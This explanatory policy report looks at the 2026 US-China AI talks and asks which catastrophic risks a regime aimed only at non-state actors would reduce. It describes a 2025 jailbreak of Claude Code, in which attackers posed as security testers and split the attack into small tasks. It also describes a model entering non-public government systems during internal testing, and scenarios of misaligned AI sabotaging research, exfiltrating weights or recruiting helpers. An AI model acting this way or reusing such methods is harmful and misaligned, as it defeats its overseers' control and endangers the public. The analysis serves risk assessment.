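# AI oversight that exempts frontier programs: which catastrophic risks it reduces and which it leaves

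## What it means to exempt frontier programs from AI oversight

In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a "protocol" for artificial intelligence (AI). Bessent told CNBC that the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models," meaning the most capable AI systems in the world. Semafor reported the remark and said Bessent called the two countries the "AI superpowers." A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist network or a criminal gang.

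A protocol like this only requires the companies that build the models to prevent outsiders from misusing them. To keep a model away from a terrorist group, a company has to protect the model's files from theft, check who its customers are, and make the model refuse to help with a weapon. The protocol doesn't govern how capable a system the company trains, how fast it moves, what work it gives the system internally, or when it should stop. Because the protocol covers only non-state actors, it also leaves the two states' armed forces and intelligence services free to use the models as they see fit.

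A third-party regime is oversight that restrains everyone outside the sponsors' own leading AI efforts (non-state groups, individuals, smaller developers, other countries) and leaves those efforts, called exempt programs, unrestrained. How much this improves safety depends on where a catastrophe would come from. For people who worry most about an outsider using a powerful model to kill on a large scale, keeping models from outsiders is most of what is needed. Others worry most about a system that its own developers can no longer correct, and restricting outsiders does little to prevent that. Both worries concern acute catastrophic risk, the chance that a sudden event causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, as opposed to harm that builds up slowly.

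### Frontier programs and who runs them

A frontier program is a leading company's or state agency's effort to build and run the most capable AI systems of the day. The work has two expensive parts. The first is training, in which the developer passes large amounts of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network performs well. Training occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months. The second is running the finished model for customers and the developer's own staff, which requires additional chips.

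This spending produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's permission, on far less hardware than training required. Some developers publish the file, which makes the system an open-weight model. So a rule about third parties mostly governs who gets the file, or who may use the model through the developer's own service. A rule about frontier programs would have to cover the chips, the training and the laboratory's internal work.

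Few organisations can afford to compete. When Bessent spoke in May of coming leaps in ability, the companies named were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Lawder, who covered the interview for Reuters. Even a generous count, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI added on the American side and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot on the Chinese, comes to around ten. (State agencies may run programs of their own, and outsiders know much less about those.)

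The computing power is just as concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected data on 500 large AI computing clusters and found about 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset is partial and more than a year old, so the shares are rough. The United States leads because American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips, and American cloud companies had the money and customers to buy them in bulk. China has large internet companies, state backing and its own chip industry, but US export controls block its access to the best American chips. Lawder notes that at the time of the Beijing summit, Washington had made exceptions for around 10 Chinese companies, clearing them to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

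China has less computing power than the United States, but its AI models are not far behind. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article of May 2026, cites a US government testing centre's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 model is about eight months behind the leading American models, and an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models lag by roughly seven months on average. These figures are averages that change as new models are released, and the article notes that the gap is wider on the hardest tasks. But because the lag is only months, a third-party regime needs both countries. If Washington restricted access to its strongest models and Beijing did not, a criminal network could wait and get an equivalent model from China, and the reverse is also true.

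### Four ways to leave a program out

Bessent's protocol bases exemptions on who the actor is. It is meant to stop particular people, and the sponsors' own developers are not among them. This is the easiest kind of exemption to spot because the speaker states it openly.

An exemption by purpose means that a rule covers a developer's work for some uses but not others. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, which the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed, excludes national defence. Military and civilian uses are fairly easy to separate for older technologies such as tanks, but the same frontier model can draft letters for an insurance company and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. The exemption can therefore apply to the most dangerous uses of a model whose harmless uses are closely supervised.

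A rule can also exempt programs by stage, applying only once a developer puts a model on the market. The EU's AI Act, for instance, largely leaves out research, testing and development before that point. The gap matters because a developer may use a model in internal deployment, meaning inside its own organisation, for months before any customer sees it, and models can affect outside systems before release. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients.

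Exemption by enforcement is the hardest to see, because a rule's wording may cover everyone while nobody checks compliance. For example, the line for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 concerns both countries' own models, but Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it has no mechanism for verification or enforcement. If either government hid an accident, it would break the agreement, but the other might never find out.

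A single arrangement can exempt frontier programs in several of these ways at once. The May protocol deliberately excludes its sponsors' developers. Nobody has appointed an inspector either, so compliance with the protocol's binding provisions depends on each government's goodwill.

### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing held one official meeting on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024, and it went poorly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says this was because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation turned to trade. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, the official talks lapsed.

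A single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, seems to have revived them. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, its newest system, could find previously unknown security flaws in software. The company withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. By July, that scheme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

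Lawder reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system, and that the Treasury was already working with the 11 largest US banks on repairs. This probably helps explain why a finance minister led talks on AI safety. Amodei estimated that Chinese developers were only six to twelve months behind Mythos, so restricting access to one American model could not contain the threat for long. On April 24, seventeen days after Anthropic's announcement, a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing, including the threat from non-state actors.

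The case for Mythos as the trigger rests on this timing and on the judgement of observers. MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point, while Geopolitechs says only that it may be a very important reason. Bessent attributed China's willingness to talk to the American lead, and told CNBC that there would probably have been no discussion if China had been ahead. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since Mythos was also the most vivid evidence of that lead.

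The Beijing summit of May 13 to 15 committed the United States and China to very little that is legally binding. Bessent described a protocol of best practices aimed at non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but the official Chinese announcement did not give its scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Several Chinese scholars wanted the dialogue to cover more than terrorists, including loss of control, the state in which people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Bessent was open that the protocol should have limits, saying it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead and that "what we don't want to do is stifle innovation."

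Within weeks, Washington imposed third-party control of its own. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to both models under export-control rules, and Anthropic took Fable off the market. The government has since lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, but in mid-July, when MacCarthy and Schonander wrote, only approved American users could use the stronger Mythos 5. The dispute was entirely about who could use the models, and an order about foreign access does not stop Anthropic from training a more capable successor.

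Bessent had expected talks with China to begin within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they began four months after it. Reuters reported on July 21 that an official dialogue was being prepared, according to Asia Times (2026), and the first exchange took place in New York in September, when Bessent met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng. The exchange was part of a round of economic and trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). In New York, the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

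Xi then came to Washington for a state visit from September 23 to 25. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same. A few hours later, Xi said at the White House that AI development should always be under human control (both statements are reported in Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

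The written outcome is short. AI is item seven of eight in the Chinese list of results, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints in full. The two sides agree to establish a dialogue in which they will "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, to meet again in November 2026, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the White House version next to the Chinese one. The two are the same in substance, but the White House version uses "Super Intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by" November rather than in November.

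These sentences oblige the two governments to hold a meeting and create a line of communication. Neither government agreed to change anything its developers do. That is why Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, could write on September 25 that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, although both governments were announcing results on AI that same weekend. The word "nonstate" had also been dropped from the agreed text. The closest equivalent was Xi's remark to Trump that the two countries should together guard against the misuse of AI, which also covers misuse by states.

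Bessent described the American expectations on November 11. The channel would carry prompt warnings of serious incidents involving either country's models, and the two governments would share good practice on evaluating advanced models and testing them before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). China's public summary listed no such work. No one had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

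Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping the technology under human control at all times. This was Xi's statement, not a joint commitment, and the account does not mention the incident channel. A day later, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

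### Where the record goes beyond third parties

Only part of the 2026 record is a third-party regime. The May protocol fits that description, but the incident channel covers what each side's own models do. Had the channel existed in June, one government might have reported the OpenAI episode in Australia to the other, if the two had agreed that it was serious enough. Such warnings are valuable because they can prevent misunderstandings. Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarises, fears that without shared criteria one government could misread a technical failure as an attack, and a working channel makes that mistake less likely. But a notification comes after the event, and a government can use the channel exactly as agreed while still allowing its companies to build whatever they like.

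The understanding on military decisions also binds the sponsors, and it runs against the usual exemption by purpose, since armed forces are normally the first users that governments leave out. Its reach depends on a threshold that nobody has defined. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent more fully, as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." It is unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as major. The requirement that humans be "involved" could mean an officer who studies each target, or one who approves a long list in a minute. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. However it works, the agreement limits only use, so an army could comply while its suppliers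 trained ever more capable systems.

Xi's general statements about human control come closest to addressing the danger inside the frontier programs. Taken strictly, the principle that AI must always stay under human control could mean that a developer who cannot show that a new system will remain correctable should not build it. Nobody on either side has drawn that conclusion in public. There is no agreed test of control, no capability level at which a developer must stop, and no one with the right to inspect the programs. In Lonergan's reading, the September arrangements would not restrain AI innovation in either country or shift the balance between them. The November statements add no limit on development either.

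Both governments have a motive for keeping it that way. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed the value of AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump had stressed the competition earlier in September, saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November, on the same day that Xi asked for coordination on safety.

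## Two threat models and the cases between them

Outsiders misusing AI and developers losing control of their AI each require a series of events, and a third-party regime helps only where it can prevent one of those events. Both can happen suddenly or slowly, and the slow versions call for different policies.

### Sudden and accumulated harm

An acute danger is a single event, or a short series of events over days or months, that could strike a society that was in reasonable shape the day before. Without that last condition, the definition would include slow harm, because slow harm can also end in a sudden event.

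In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her example of the accumulative case is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment. A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The blackout is sudden, but the risk is accumulative because the damage from earlier years is the main reason it is ruinous.

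Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of risk need different institutions. For decisive risk, she wants central controls like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. A third-party regime would reduce accumulative risk a little by hindering some of the criminals in her scenario, but it would not address unemployment or state surveillance.

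Acute catastrophes can also be much smaller than the ones philosophers usually discuss. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (more than a billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would fall far short of that death toll, but any government would still consider it an acute catastrophe.

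Loss of control can also happen slowly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a passive version, in which people hand over more and more decisions because of competition or trust until they can no longer follow what the systems do. The acute form is the active version, in which a system works around or against its overseers.

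### How misuse leads to catastrophe

A catastrophe through misuse starts with a person willing to kill on a large scale. That person needs access to a capable model, through an account, a stolen copy or downloaded weights. The model has to provide uplift, meaning more help than textbooks, search engines and hired experts would give. The attacker also needs materials, such as a pathogen and a laboratory. A hacker needs far fewer, which is one reason cyberattacks with AI are already common and biological attacks with AI are not. Finally, the defences have to fail, for example because the police miss the plot or the vaccine comes too late.

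If any one of these is missing, the attack fails, so defenders can choose where to intervene. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The measures companies take under a third-party regime act on two of the links. Security and customer checks limit access, and refusals limit uplift. Making a model forget dangerous knowledge would also limit uplift, though nobody has yet managed that reliably. Monitoring catches some attackers in the act, and developers can use AI to repair critical software before attackers exploit it.

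The risk depends heavily on how many people try. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% if ten people try and nearly 10% if a thousand do. When each attempt is this unlikely to succeed, a regime that halves the number of people with access roughly halves the risk.

### How loss of control leads to catastrophe

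According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, people who lose control of an AI system have "no clear path to regaining control." Loss of control requires a highly capable system, aims that its developers did not intend, an opportunity to act on those aims, and a failure by people to correct the system in time, but it does not require a hostile person.

The second threat model is misalignment. Developers train a model on tasks whose results they can check, and the model may learn an aim that produces good results on those tasks but different results in new situations. Its opportunity to cause harm comes from the work people give it, which may include access to computers, money or the developer's own code. Overseers can't correct the problem if they don't notice it, or if they notice it only after they can no longer shut the system down.

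An unintended aim could be dangerous even if it is dull. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give the usual reason. Power, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to seek them whatever its final goal is. Sharadin objects that extreme power may serve most goals no better than a moderate amount, and that trying to seize it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these downsides shrink as the system's advantage over people grows, and that developers have incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which more is always better. The objection seems strong for a system that people could still defeat, but much weaker for one they could not. If that is right, the same misaligned aim becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable.

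Several researchers now measure the components of the risk separately. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the scores, so a very low score on any one of them makes the total low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the terms means, motive and opportunity in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

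As with misuse, one strong safeguard can be enough. Uuk and colleagues note that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that good containment might also control a misaligned one. People can also lose control without an AI taking it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause this, and a system that wrecked communications and power supplies could leave nobody in charge.

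### Where the two differ

Acute loss of control would most likely begin in one of the ten or so frontier programs, because it requires a system that can outmaneuver its overseers, and those programs have the most capable systems. Misuse could come from any of the millions of people who can use a powerful model, though nearly all of them are harmless. It requires only a model capable enough to help with one weapon. A year-old model may have that ability, and its copies retain it as they spread.

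The two threat models also differ in intent. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. Threats of punishment deter some hostile people, but a developer who loses control by accident intended no harm. A fine can't undo a permanent loss of control, although the prospect of one might make the developer more careful beforehand. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse covers only harm "against the intent of the developer," which suits a company protecting its own product. It leaves out harm that the developer itself intends, which a government needs to consider when deciding whom to exempt.

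Both threats begin before a model's public release, so rules that take effect at release come late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, even if the developer never uses them. Shutting down a public service ends misuse through that service, but the weights can still be stolen. A misaligned system could also cause harm during training or internal use. Good security against outsiders protects the weights from theft, but it doesn't protect against an AI agent that the developer has already given access to its systems.

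### Bostrom's types of vulnerability

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey. He asks what would happen if we drew a black one, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. He argues that nobody should be confident that no such technology exists, though he doesn't claim that one does. He sorts the possible dangers by who would do the damage and why.

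In what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but among billions there would be enough. Terrorist misuse of AI is a danger of this type. His remedy is preventive policing, which stops people before they act. Every country has to take part, because one with lax rules becomes a base for attacks on all the others. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore be good, but only a start.

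Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows even roughly how many willing attackers it would take. If that number could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, halving the pool changes the outcome in about 7.5% of cases. This reduction is much smaller than in the arithmetic above, where halving the number of people halved the risk, because Bostrom is considering a technology so easy to use that most attempts succeed. Controls on access therefore help most while an attack is still hard.

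A Type-2a vulnerability comes from a few powerful actors with strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a world where whichever nuclear power strikes first survives. Policing citizens doesn't help, since the danger comes from the governments. It might even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at controlling their own populations. What would help is an authority or agreement that binds the powers themselves. (A related type, 2b, covers the combined effect of many small harmful acts, as in climate change, and is close to Kasirzadeh's slow route.)

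In a Type-0 vulnerability, devastation is inadvertent. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. At the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, American scientists had relied on calculations that correctly predicted a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

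Loss of control is unintended, but it can be either Type-0 or Type-2a. Bostrom distinguishes them by asking whether the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate with their rivals. He imagines that the scientists of the 1940s had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get there first. That disaster would have been an accident, but it fits Type-2a because rivalry would have caused it. Loss of control of an AI system would be Type-0 if the company honestly but wrongly believed the system was safe, and Type-2a if it suspected a serious risk but continued because a competitor would otherwise overtake it.

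Better testing and more caution can prevent an honest mistake, but they do much less against rivalry, where one cautious developer may fall behind. Even for honest mistakes, Bostrom says, caution by the leader helps only if careless followers don't rush in afterwards. This favours a third-party regime, because it holds back followers. If the leading programs chose to slow down, the regime would protect the time they had gained, but it doesn't give them a reason to slow down.

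Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, makes a similar division, listing terrorist use, military escalation and misaligned systems as separate reasons for the United States and China to talk. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that arms control dealt chiefly with states that threatened other states. A protocol on non-state actors addresses a problem that arms control mostly left aside, but it does not address threats between states.

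### If nothing dangerous left the exempt programs

Suppose that a third-party regime worked perfectly from tomorrow. No thief could steal the weights, no outsider could train a dangerous model, and no customer could get dangerous help. Terrorists and criminals would still have their older methods and whatever models they had already downloaded, but the newest AI would add nothing to what they could do. That would be a very large gain. These catastrophes would remain possible:

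- A misaligned system does something irreversible from inside an exempt program. It has no need to escape if its developer already lets it write important code or help to build its successor. METR lists sabotage of AI research among the possible harms from internal agents.
- An employee or executive uses the system for private or ideological ends, in secret, and with more ability than any outsider ever had.
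- A sponsoring government uses it to attack another country or to seize power at home, or the race between the two governments leads to a war.
- A system causes a disaster by mistake. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. They think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, since ordinary safety engineering works well against mistakes.

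The regime can't lower any of these risks much, however well it works, because it operates at the boundary of the exempt programs and these events begin inside them. How likely each event is is a separate question. Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for active loss of control from systems up to mid-2025 as only "weakly plausible," which is a grade for the strength of the evidence and not a probability.

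### If the leading systems were aligned and anyone could use them

In the reverse case, researchers have solved alignment and the best systems are open to everyone. The result depends on whose intentions the systems follow. If they follow the user's, a user who wants to start a plague has a highly capable and obedient assistant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the "AGI alignment dilemma," where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that outperforms people at virtually all mental work. Aligning AGI lowers the risk of a takeover but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people can use a system to carry out a plan only if it reliably does what they ask.

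A system could instead follow its developer's intentions, including that it firmly refuse to help with mass murder. It would then be fairly safe to let anyone use it. This works only while the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some approaches to alignment need not raise the risk of misuse, but argue that many current techniques plausibly do.

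Ordinary people and governments would have the same aligned systems for defence, which might be enough in areas where defence is easy. In software, for example, one patch can protect millions of computers. With a pandemic, the attacker needs to succeed only once while the defenders have to treat everyone, so the defenders would be at a disadvantage even with equal access to AI.

So restricting third parties is most valuable if alignment goes well. Someone optimistic about alignment but pessimistic about human nature should want strong restrictions on third parties. They should still worry about who keeps control of the systems, because an aligned AI controlled by only a few people gives them enormous power.

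### Cases that belong to both

Shah and colleagues say plainly that their categories overlap, and real incidents will often combine the two chains.

Stolen weights are mainly a misuse problem, and a third-party regime would cover the theft if the thief worked for a criminal gang. A protocol against non-state actors doesn't forbid one sponsor's spies from stealing the other sponsor's model, although a company that secures its files against gangs also makes them harder for spies to steal. Theft also adds to the risk of loss of control, because the thief runs the model without the developer's monitoring. Some of the measures that stop a person from taking the weights, such as limits on who can copy the file, also reduce the risk of loss of control by making it harder for a misaligned system to send its own weights out.

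A misaligned model that its developer releases openly is harder to classify. If the developer is a small company outside the exempt programs, the regime can forbid the release. But an exempt program might also publish such a model. Huang and colleagues count models from DeepSeek and Moonshot among the open ones they tested. A strict regime would stop exempt programs from publishing anything that helps terrorists, and would probably check by asking the model for help with weapons. A misaligned model that refused every such request would pass, and its developer couldn't correct the copies people had already downloaded. The main mitigating factor is that open models tend to trail the best closed ones by some months, so defenders would usually have stronger systems.

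A rogue AI might also recruit a human helper. METR mentions that an agent might win supporters through persuasion or coercion, and Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that gets a malicious person to smuggle its weights out. A system without robots needs people to do physical work, so it depends on some of the same materials as a terrorist does. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies should make synthetic DNA to order, in place of machines that anyone can buy. Checks at those companies would stop a suspicious order whether a terrorist or an AI was behind it. The third-party regime could detect such a plot only by detecting the helper, and only if the helper is an outsider. It would miss an engineer with authorised access who came to believe that the system deserved its freedom, or a contractor who thought the instructions came from a manager.

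The last case has already happened. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked innocent alone. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

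Anthropic mapped the operation over ten days, banned the accounts as it found them, and warned the victims. Outsiders have had to take the attribution largely on trust. The Express Tribune reported that Anthropic had not released the technical details other security firms would need to check it, and that the embassy in Washington declined to comment.

This was espionage and nowhere near a catastrophe, but it is a good test of a third-party regime's limits. Anthropic's safeguards reached this case, and its monitoring would have caught the same behaviour from a criminal gang. If the attribution is right, an agreement about non-state actors would not have covered the group, because it was working for one of the two sponsors. The same operators could also switch to a model from their own country's exempt programs, leaving an American company with no account to ban.

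State and non-state attackers are also getting harder to tell apart. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from a Russian espionage operation to lone individuals, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. A company can block a hostile account without knowing whom the user works for, but a government has to find that out before it can invoke an agreement limited to non-state actors.

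## How far controls on third parties reduce catastrophic misuse

The case for controls on third parties starts with an interest that the United States and China share. If a terrorist released an engineered disease, it would kill both Americans and Chinese, and neither government has to give up its position in AI to make that less likely. Both governments can also act, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

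Kyle Chan and three other specialists make this case in *AI risks from non-state actors*, published by the Brookings Institution. Their essays came out of unofficial talks on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. One of the four, Zheng Lefeng, thinks this subject is easier for the United States and China than most others, because the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, not to constrain either country's AI development. Another, Qi Haotian, writes that preventing attacks by such actors is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals."

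A regime like this could also start quickly, because companies already use most of the tools and nobody has to solve alignment first. Each government can check part of the other's compliance from outside by testing whether the other country's public models refuse dangerous requests.

### Safeguards on model outputs

Safeguards on outputs limit how much a model can help someone cause harm. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and often adds a classifier, a second program that reads the conversation and blocks it if it turns to a subject such as weapons. Chan's first proposal is for the United States and China to agree on common safeguards of this kind for cyber, chemical and biological uses.

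He wants them to be common because of "safety arbitrage," where attackers look for the least restrictive system in either country. An attacker can get the best help any available model will give, so one lax company can undo the work of several strict ones. Suppose five companies have equally good models and four of them block all dangerous biology. Attackers will use the fifth. If the fifth company adopts the same guardrails, attackers have to use a weaker model. The last company to join therefore adds far more safety than the first, and an agreement that leaves out even one capable developer loses much of its value.

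A determined user can sometimes get around guardrails. In 2025, a group used Claude Code for espionage by posing as security testers. Stricter guardrails would help, but they would also block honest users, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question.

### Customer checks and staged access

Customer checks limit misuse at the point of access. A company that knows who is asking can help a vaccine researcher and refuse a terrorist. A university laboratory that has proved its identity gets more freedom than an anonymous account.

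Companies can also give defenders access to a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In software, even a few months' head start can have a lasting effect, because a flaw that defenders have repaired is no use to an attacker who gets the model later. A head start helps less in biology, because nobody can vaccinate people against a disease that doesn't exist yet.

The main weakness of customer checks is resale. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A reseller passes the company's checks and then sells the access to people who would fail them. Companies therefore have to monitor how an account is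 used after it opens, which they can't do for an open-weight model.

### Shared information on threat actors

A company that bans an account knows only what happened on its own service. If the same person tries to misuse an American model and then a Chinese one, neither company sees both attempts. Chan's second proposal is for the United States and China to share information about attempted misuse, including what the users asked for, how they behaved and who they might be. This would help defenders at a late stage, when someone already has a model and a plan but has not yet carried out the plan.

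The two countries have shared information about terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, though Chan admits that the sharing was limited. Technical details are the easiest to share. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of December 5, lists internet addresses and other traces left by AI-driven attacks, and a company in Shanghai can use the list as easily as one in Chicago. Names and conversations are harder to share because they can reveal how a government gathers intelligence. A government could also abuse the arrangement by reporting its political opponents as threat actors.

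Chan's third proposal is an emergency line for cases where, for example, a criminal group attacks one country and frames the other. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could serve as that line. It might keep such an attack from leading to a conflict between two nuclear powers, though it wouldn't prevent the attack itself.

### Screening of DNA orders

Many biologists order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with the DNA of dangerous pathogens and checks that the customer has a good reason to want it. Screening restricts materials rather than AI, so it works whichever AI model the attacker used, including a stolen or downloaded one. It is therefore the best protection if the controls on AI fail.

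Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings recommends screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA. He is cautious about how much any government could verify. Biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear programs visible, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no system for checking compliance, decades after most countries signed it. A customer whom one supplier refuses can also try a supplier in a country that doesn't require screening.

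These tools stop more attempts together than any one of them does alone, but fewer than they would if they worked independently. Suppose guardrails, customer checks and DNA screening each stop half of the attempts that reach them. If they worked independently, one attempt in eight would get past all three. But an attacker who downloads an open model avoids both the guardrails and the customer checks, and then has a one in two chance of getting past the screening.

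### What laboratory evidence shows about biological uplift

The largest public experiment on biological uplift comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The trial gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

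The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers used a harmless virus. The judges didn't know which participants had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly how much AI helps when a company doesn't filter it.

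Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. AI seems to have helped more with the smaller steps. In growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a gap that chance could just about explain, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI reduces the chance of success, to 2.62.

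Mid-2025 models did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It is less clear whether they helped moderately, because so few people completed the central tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

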